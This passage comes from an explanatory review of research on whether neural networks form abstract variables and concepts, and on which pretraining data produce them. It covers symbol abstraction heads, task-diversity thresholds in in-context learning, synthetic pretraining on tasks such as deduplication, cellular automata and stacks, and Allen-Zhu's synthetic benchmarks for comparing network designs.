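This is strong evidence that a plain transformer can develop something like the variables that Fodor and Pylyshyn thought neural networks lacked. The variables are not completely abstract, however, because the outputs of the first two groups of heads still contained traces of the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest that this might explain why language models, like people, reason better about some subjects than others. The task also involves only one relation, sameness, and is easy enough that psychologists have tested seven-month-old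 infants on similar patterns.

The study also does not show that broad pretraining is needed. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained transformers from scratch on such patterns alone. Symbol abstraction heads appeared in the first layer, but the other two groups did not. Instead, the network stored the two words of the unfinished example separately and rotated its internal representation according to the rule, so that the correct word reached the output. Two networks can therefore form the same abstraction but apply it differently.

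Li and Webb also changed the role encoded at the end of the example and counted how often the answer switched to the one given by the opposite rule. The rate was 100% for both transformers and a simple network without attention, although nobody yet knows how the simple network implements the variables.

A network could answer correctly without having such variables. In one version of the training data, each word appeared only as A or only as B. Networks trained on this version were still nearly perfect on new sequences of the same kind, but the switch rate fell from 98% to almost zero. They had evidently learned which role goes with each word.

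The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes research on units that are active in several languages. These units make up a larger share of newer models, and switching them off harms performance disproportionately more than switching off units specific to one language. This suggests abstraction over a much wider range of cases than letter patterns, although units shared by several languages need not encode the same concept in each.

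### Whether the abstractions match people's

A network could represent a variable perfectly consistently and still divide up the world differently from us. For example, models used rules based on colour numbers in the ConceptARC puzzles.

The geometry of representations in brains and networks has some similarities. Ito and colleagues scanned people's brains during the task with 64 combinations of rules. Parallelism was highest in sensory areas for the sensory rules, in association areas for the logical rules, and in motor areas for the motor rules. In a pretrained network with three hidden layers, it peaked in the first layer for the sensory rules, in the second for the logical rules, and in the last two for the motor rules. However, any system that turns sights and sounds into finger movements is likely to follow roughly this order, so the resemblance is weaker evidence of shared concepts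 than it looks.

Primates also acquire such representations through learning. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* followed neurons that distinguish two contexts, signalled by blue and green in one set of stimuli and by pink and khaki in a later set. Early on, a neuron's preference in one set did not reliably predict its preference in the other. After learning, the two preferences were correlated at 0.37, and a probe trained on one set worked on the other.

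Minyoung Huh and colleagues made a broader claim in 2024, the Platonic representation hypothesis. They argue that as networks improve, their representations converge on a shared model of the reality behind the data, even if one network learns from text and another from images. To test this, they took pictures with captions, found each item's nearest neighbours in a language model and in a vision model, and measured how much the two sets overlapped. Larger and more capable language models overlapped more with the vision model, but the overlap reached only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the researchers left open whether that is a lot or a little. The test also measures only agreement between networks. People's concepts depend on their bodies and purposes as well as on the structure of the world, so networks could converge with each other without converging with people.

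Abstraction alignment, a method Angie Boggust and colleagues introduced in 2024, directly compares a model's abstractions with people's. It starts with a human-written hierarchy of concepts, such as one that puts oaks and maples under "tree". Suppose an image classifier gives a picture a 50% probability of being an oak and 45% of being a maple. These add up to 95% for "tree", so the species is uncertain but the category is nearly certain. If the classifier had split its probability between "oak" and "shark", moving up one level would not have reduced the uncertainty. A model whose confusions mostly disappear one level up has learned relations like those in the hierarchy. The method measures how closely a model's mistakes follow human categories, but the result depends on which hierarchy the researchers choose, and people classify things in more than one way.

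Both abstraction alignment and probes need people to name the concepts in advance. In 2021, John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, proposed building an instrument that would read out a system's concepts without such a list, much as a thermometer reads temperature. The proposal rests on what Wentworth calls the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that a small summary of most things is enough to predict their effects at a distance. For example, one can predict a car's path from its position and speed, without tracking each atom. Wentworth expects many different kinds of learner to arrive at roughly the same summaries, and expects these to be the concepts people use.

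If so, researchers could look for the summaries themselves and compare them across networks. One difficulty, seen in the orbit experiments, is that Kepler's ellipses and Newton's forces are both good summaries of an orbit, and people use both. A method would have to distinguish which one a network has learned, and Sutter and colleagues' work on random networks shows that a flexible enough method could easily find either, even in a network that has learned neither.

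## Which pretraining data produce abstraction

Comparing a pretrained network with a randomly initialised one shows whether pretraining helps, but not which property of the data is responsible. Web text is plentiful, varied and highly structured. To separate the effects of these properties, researchers train the same network in the same way on datasets that differ in only one of them.

### Recalling tasks or learning a method

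Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, varied the number of tasks. Each task was a hidden list of eight coefficients, w. A small transformer saw up to 16 examples in its prompt, each consisting of eight numbers x and a result

y = w · x + noise,

and had to predict the result for a new x. The researchers drew a fixed stock of tasks for pretraining and generated fresh examples from them throughout. They then tested the network on tasks outside the stock.

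A network can do well on the stock in two ways. It can store all the tasks, check which of them best fit the examples in the prompt, and predict from those. Or it can calculate the coefficients from the examples by ridge regression, a standard statistical method that works for any task:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy.

Here X and y hold the examples, σ² is the variance of the noise and I is the identity matrix.

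Suppose each task has only one coefficient, and the stock contains two tasks, with coefficients 1 and 4. The prompt gives the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), so the true coefficient is 2. A network that recalls tasks predicts 3 for x = 3, because 1 fits the examples far better than 4. With σ² = 0.25, ridge regression estimates the coefficient as (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) / (1² + 2² + 0.25), or about 1.9, and predicts 5.7, close to the correct answer of 6.

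With up to about 64 tasks in the stock, the network behaved like ideal recall, doing very well on those tasks and poorly on others. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. To find where the change happens, Raventós and colleagues trained on more examples of the same tasks. With 1,024 to 16,384 tasks, the extra examples made the network rely more on recall, and its predictions on new tasks moved away from those of ridge regression. With 32,768 tasks, the extra examples brought it closer to ridge regression. The threshold therefore lies between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, and below it, more data without more variety makes generalisation worse.

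Above the threshold, the network predicted its training tasks less accurately than ideal recall would, and no method can beat ideal recall on a fixed set of tasks. If only prediction error counted, recall would therefore be the better solution. But the compression argument also counts the bits needed to describe the model. Recall has to store 262,144 numbers for 32,768 tasks with eight coefficients each, while the formula for ridge regression stays the same length however many tasks there are. Two further results fit this explanation. Weight decay lowered the threshold, though it also made predictions worse, and a smaller network switched away from recall with only 2,048 to 4,096 tasks.

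A large set of pretraining tasks can also consist of tasks that are nearly alike. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, varied how similar the training tasks were. Each task was a direction in ten-dimensional space. The training tasks came from a cap of the sphere of directions, like the region around the North Pole on a globe, and the test tasks came from the whole sphere. When the cap extended less than about 120° from the pole, the networks performed well only on tasks from the cap. With larger caps, they performed about equally well across the whole sphere.

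In ten dimensions, a cap of 120° covers about 94% of the sphere, so generalising from it to the whole sphere is a smaller step than it sounds. More surprisingly, a network trained on tasks from a 45° cap, which covers less than 1% of the sphere, did better near the opposite pole than it could have by choosing the closest training task. Networks trained on few tasks memorised them, and networks trained on many similar tasks could solve new ones of the same kind. Only training on many varied tasks produced a method that worked across the whole sphere, though the specialised networks needed fewer examples than this general method on familiar kinds of task.

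Networks can also lose a general method after learning it. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed number of Markov chains, which are random processes whose next state depends only on the current one. A network can predict the next state by working out which chain produced the sequence and recalling that chain's table of probabilities, or by counting what followed earlier occurrences of the current state. The second method works for any chain.

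Gibson and colleagues found two thresholds in the number of tables. Above the lower one, the networks learned to count because the counting mechanism formed before recall did. Between the two thresholds, they eventually replaced counting with recall if training continued. Near the higher threshold, halving the remaining distance to it made counting last about four times as long. Above it, the networks went on counting, apparently because there were too many tables to store and retrieve reliably. In modular addition the order was reversed, and the rule appeared after the memorised answers.

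The switch from recall to a general method seems robust. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) found it under a range of conditions in linear regression and in problems about drawing balls from urns.

These results suggest that language models need varied data, not just more of it, but the thresholds don't carry over to them. Raventós and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to divide a text corpus into tasks and count them. A larger network can also store more, so it might memorise a corpus that is varied enough to make a smaller one generalise. And the new regression tasks all used the same formula as the training tasks with different numbers, so they differed from them much less than a car journey differs from a computer game.

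### Much of the benefit without any concepts

Very narrow data can also provide much of what pretraining on text provides. Wu, Li and Liang (2022), in *Insights into Pre-training via Simpler Synthetic Tasks*, pretrained a T5 model with 60 million weights on a task called Set, which consists of deleting repeated symbols. For example, "a a c b a b" becomes "a c b". The symbols have no meaning. They then fine-tuned the model on six practical tasks, including summarising news, answering questions about a passage, translating Java code into C# and predicting the ingredients of a chemical reaction. For each task they calculated

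share of benefit = (score − score from random weights) / (score after normal pretraining − score from random weights).

The table shows three of the six tasks and the average share across all six. In the commands column, the model translates requests to a digital assistant into a formal notation.

| Pretraining | Summaries | Commands | Questions on a passage | Average share of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
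| None | 18.9 | 38.6 | 17.2 | 0% |
| Copying symbols | 30.2 | 68.6 | 26.1 | 46% |
| Set | 32.8 | 71.7 | 48.3 | 65% |
| Wikipedia, 10,000 steps | 34.0 | 71.6 | 67.1 | 77% |
| Web text, 524,000 steps | 35.8 | 81.0 | 77.5 | 100% |

A more elaborate synthetic task, based on three forms of logical inference, gave 67%, hardly more than Set.

Wu and colleagues then removed everything a synthetically pretrained network had learned except the scale of its weights. They replaced each table of weights with random numbers that had the same mean and standard deviation. A network that started from these numbers still got 39% of the benefit of normal pretraining. Changing only the initial size of a scaling factor applied before attention gave 21% of it.

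A gain over random weights is weak evidence that pretraining taught the network concepts, because part of the gain may come from bad scaling of the random network's initial weights. The same problem weakens the comparison with random networks in the grammar experiment, although better scaling alone seems unlikely to let a network transfer a grammar from one vocabulary to another. A fairer control would be a network whose random weights have the same statistics as the pretrained weights.

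The other 61% of the benefit doesn't necessarily consist of concepts. A better choice of initial weights might recover more of it, and Set itself teaches the network to compare symbols and copy them selectively, which is useful in many tasks. The average is also rough, because normal pretraining improved the code and chemistry scores by less than five points, so small differences in those scores change the percentages a lot.

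None of the six tasks was designed to test abstraction. Pretraining on text seems to provide something that the synthetic tasks don't. This is clearest in answering questions about a passage, where pretraining on the synthetic task Set gave only about half the benefit of pretraining on text. Text also did better than the synthetic tasks on code and chemistry, and 10,000 steps of pretraining on Wikipedia helped more than 10,000 steps on Set.

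### Abstract data before text

Later experiments trained models briefly on synthetic data before ordinary pretraining. *Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) used data generated by simple procedures such as sorting, deleting duplicates and balancing brackets. In small models, training on balanced brackets raised accuracy from about 10% to 98% on a task that required finding an item in a long list.

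In the main comparisons on text, code and mathematics, the synthetic phase made up only 0.1–0.3% of the training data. Models given this phase needed 55% as much web text, 67% as much code or 86% as much mathematics to reach the same prediction error as models without it. These figures come from small models trained on about a billion tokens. Jiang and colleagues also found improvements in models with up to 1.3 billion weights and with up to 10.5 billion training tokens, still far below commercial scale.

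They ran two controls that bear on the 2022 result. When they shuffled the symbols within each sequence, which preserves their frequencies but destroys the structure, the benefit disappeared. When they shuffled the weights within each layer after the synthetic phase, accuracy fell sharply. The scale of the weights therefore can't explain most of the benefit, at least on the small algorithmic tasks used in these controls.

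*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han et al., 2026) uses data in which every sequence follows a different rule. Each sequence shows a grid of 144 cells changing over time, and the rule is a small network with random weights that determines each cell's next state from its neighbourhood. Memorising rules from other sequences doesn't help, so the language model has to infer the rule from the earlier grids to predict the later ones.

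The models had between 400 million and 3 billion weights. After training on 164 million tokens from the automata, they learned from text, code and mathematics up to 1.6 times as fast and ended with about 4–6% lower perplexity, a measure of prediction error. This first phase even worked better than one of 1.6 billion tokens of text. All the models trained on billions of tokens of ordinary data afterwards, so a first phase of text gave them more of the same kind of data, while the automata added something different. The results therefore don't show that automata can replace text.

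Training on automata may help partly by giving models a mechanism for finding and continuing earlier patterns. Models trained on automata had 22 times as many attention heads that look back for a match to the current token as models with random weights. Training on automata also gave better results than random weights with matching statistics. But reasoning improved only modestly. With 32 attempts per problem, the success rate on school mathematics problems rose from 36.6% to 37.9%.

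The best kind of automaton depended on what the model was trained on next. Lee and colleagues measured complexity by how much gzip could compress the automata's sequences. Fairly regular automata, whose sequences compressed to 30–40% of their original size, worked best for code, and less regular ones worked best for web text. The code compressed to 32% and the web text to 60–70%. This is a reason to doubt that one amount of structure is best for every kind of data.

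### A stack helps and a queue does not

The orbit experiments showed that lower prediction error may not mean better abstraction. *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested the ability to answer questions that require several facts in sequence. For example, answering "Where was the director of this film born?" requires finding the director first and then the birthplace.

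Their synthetic task simulates a stack, a memory in which the last item added is the first one removed. The model must report the items that remain after a sequence of additions and removals. For example, adding A, adding B, removing an item and adding C leaves A and C. A matched task uses the same inputs and changes only the removal rule. It simulates a queue, which removes the oldest item first, so the same sequence leaves B and C.

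The models had 135 million and 360 million weights. About 1% of their pretraining data came from the stack task, and the researchers later fine-tuned them on 20,000 questions. On the hardest question set, the stack phase improved the smaller model's score by 3.9 points. The models improved on questions where one step depends on the previous one, but not consistently on comparing independent facts. Their prediction error on text was about the same as without the stack phase, though slightly higher for the larger model.

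Models trained on the queue task reached a similar prediction error on text but did worse on the questions than models with no synthetic phase. So neither general practice with symbols nor better-scaled weights can explain the result. Shinnick and colleagues also tried the stack task with the final items in random order, and this kept much of the benefit. They don't explain why a stack helps and a queue doesn't. One guess is that stacks help because they, like chained questions, involve setting something aside and returning to it, but nobody has yet traced such a mechanism inside the network.

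The stack task helped most when it came before the text, less when it came partway through, and not at all when it came afterwards. The advantage of starting with it lasted through billions of tokens of text. This fits the skull experiment, where later features built on early symmetry.

The evidence is narrow because it comes from only two small models and one successful task. But questions about films and people differ from wordless stack training much more than a regression formula differs from the same formula with new coefficients. The models still needed fine-tuning to show this transfer, so the stack phase seems to have made the ability easier to learn, and there is no sign that it produced the ability on its own.

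### Small synthetic tests as predictors

Findings from toy data are useful only if they hold for real training. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu, then a researcher at Meta, put this to an unusually expensive test. Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) introduces five synthetic tasks for comparing network designs:

- Depo: follow a chain of links given in random order. If A leads to C and C leads to B, two steps from A end at B.
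- Brevo: list everything that an item depends on, directly or indirectly.
- Capo: memorise invented biographies.
- Mano: work out arithmetic expressions modulo 23 without writing down any steps.
- Lano: learn sentences from an invented grammar.

Synthetic tasks are useful partly because random variation can obscure differences between models trained on ordinary text. When Allen-Zhu trained models with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of such text, some benchmark scores varied randomly between runs by 2–4 percentage points, as much as many supposed improvements. The synthetic tasks showed clear differences in models with fewer than 100 million weights. They also led to the Canon layer, a new component that mixes information from the three preceding tokens directly into each position.

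Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) checks the predictions in 64 training runs, using models with 1.3, 3 or 8 billion weights trained on 1–2 trillion tokens of web text. Each run of the largest size cost about $100,000. The runs compare transformers, which can look back at every earlier token, with three "linear" designs, which compress the preceding text into a fixed-size memory.

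| Prediction from the synthetic tasks | 100 billion tokens of text | 1–2 trillion tokens of text |
|---|---|---|
| Canon layers improve transformers | No clear gain | Confirmed in every matched comparison |
| With Canon layers, the simplest linear design matches a more elaborate one | Unclear because of noise | Confirmed |
| Linear designs are worse at retrieving facts from the prompt | Visible but less convincing | Confirmed |
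| Linear designs learn chains of links more slowly than transformers | Not testable, as all models failed | Still not testable, as nearly all models failed |

With Canon layers, the largest transformer needed about 30% fewer training tokens to reach the same score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. When five simple statements of people's birth years were interspersed with 500 tokens of unrelated text, transformers found the right year at least 99.5% of the time, while linear models found it 72% to 98% of the time. The standard benchmarks had not shown this gap.

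The last row of the table is based on a simple test in which the prompt gives the birth years of three people and then links three others to them, as in "Dora was born in the same year as Ann". The model must complete a sentence with Dora's birth year. With three years to choose from, guessing is right a third of the time. Even when the prompt contained nothing else, every model scored within five percentage points of guessing except the transformers with 8 billion weights, which reached about 50%. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of that advantage. Rewording the prompt or using cities instead of years did not change the conclusion.

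The models could retrieve a year stated directly and had almost certainly seen the phrase "the same year as" many times, but they could not reliably combine the two steps. This is surprising if broad text produces abstraction, because web text must contain many passages where one fact leads to another. However, the models had to give the year immediately, without first writing "Ann", and they had no training after pretraining. Only the largest transformers did better than guessing, so bigger models with more data may well learn the skill. The result doesn't apply to current reasoning models, which can write out the link.

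Allen-Zhu recommends including simple reasoning examples early in pretraining. The stack experiment supports this advice, but the 64 runs don't test it, since they all used the same text and differed only in network design.

### How far toy results carry over

In these runs, several differences found in models about 80 times smaller reappeared at 8 billion weights, which weakens the blanket objection that results from toy data are uninformative about real models. The runs also show that a failure to reproduce a toy result can be misleading. A researcher who had looked for the benefit of Canon layers with 100 billion tokens of text would have wrongly concluded that it existed only in synthetic tasks.

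The synthetic tests did not predict every result, however. They suggested that Canon layers never do harm, but one linear model with 1.3 billion weights lost about two points on MMLU when Allen-Zhu added them. Allen-Zhu also designed the tasks, the layers and the large comparison, and independent teams might choose other tasks and get a different ranking. The best evidence that findings carry over from synthetic to natural sequences is for general components such as retrieval, which both require.

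The evidence on training data is less complete. Training on procedural data and cellular automata improved real language models, so something learned from toy data carries over to text. Jiang and colleagues found that, for natural language, the useful part of the synthetic training was in the layers that process each position separately. Lee and colleagues found it mostly in the attention layers, and keeping the other layers made results on web text worse. The two groups used different synthetic data, so both may be right. If they are, a finding about one synthetic task can't be generalized to all synthetic data.

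Nobody has confirmed that the diversity thresholds exist in natural language data. A test would require corpora of the same size with different numbers of tasks, and researchers would first have to define what counts as one task in a page of text.
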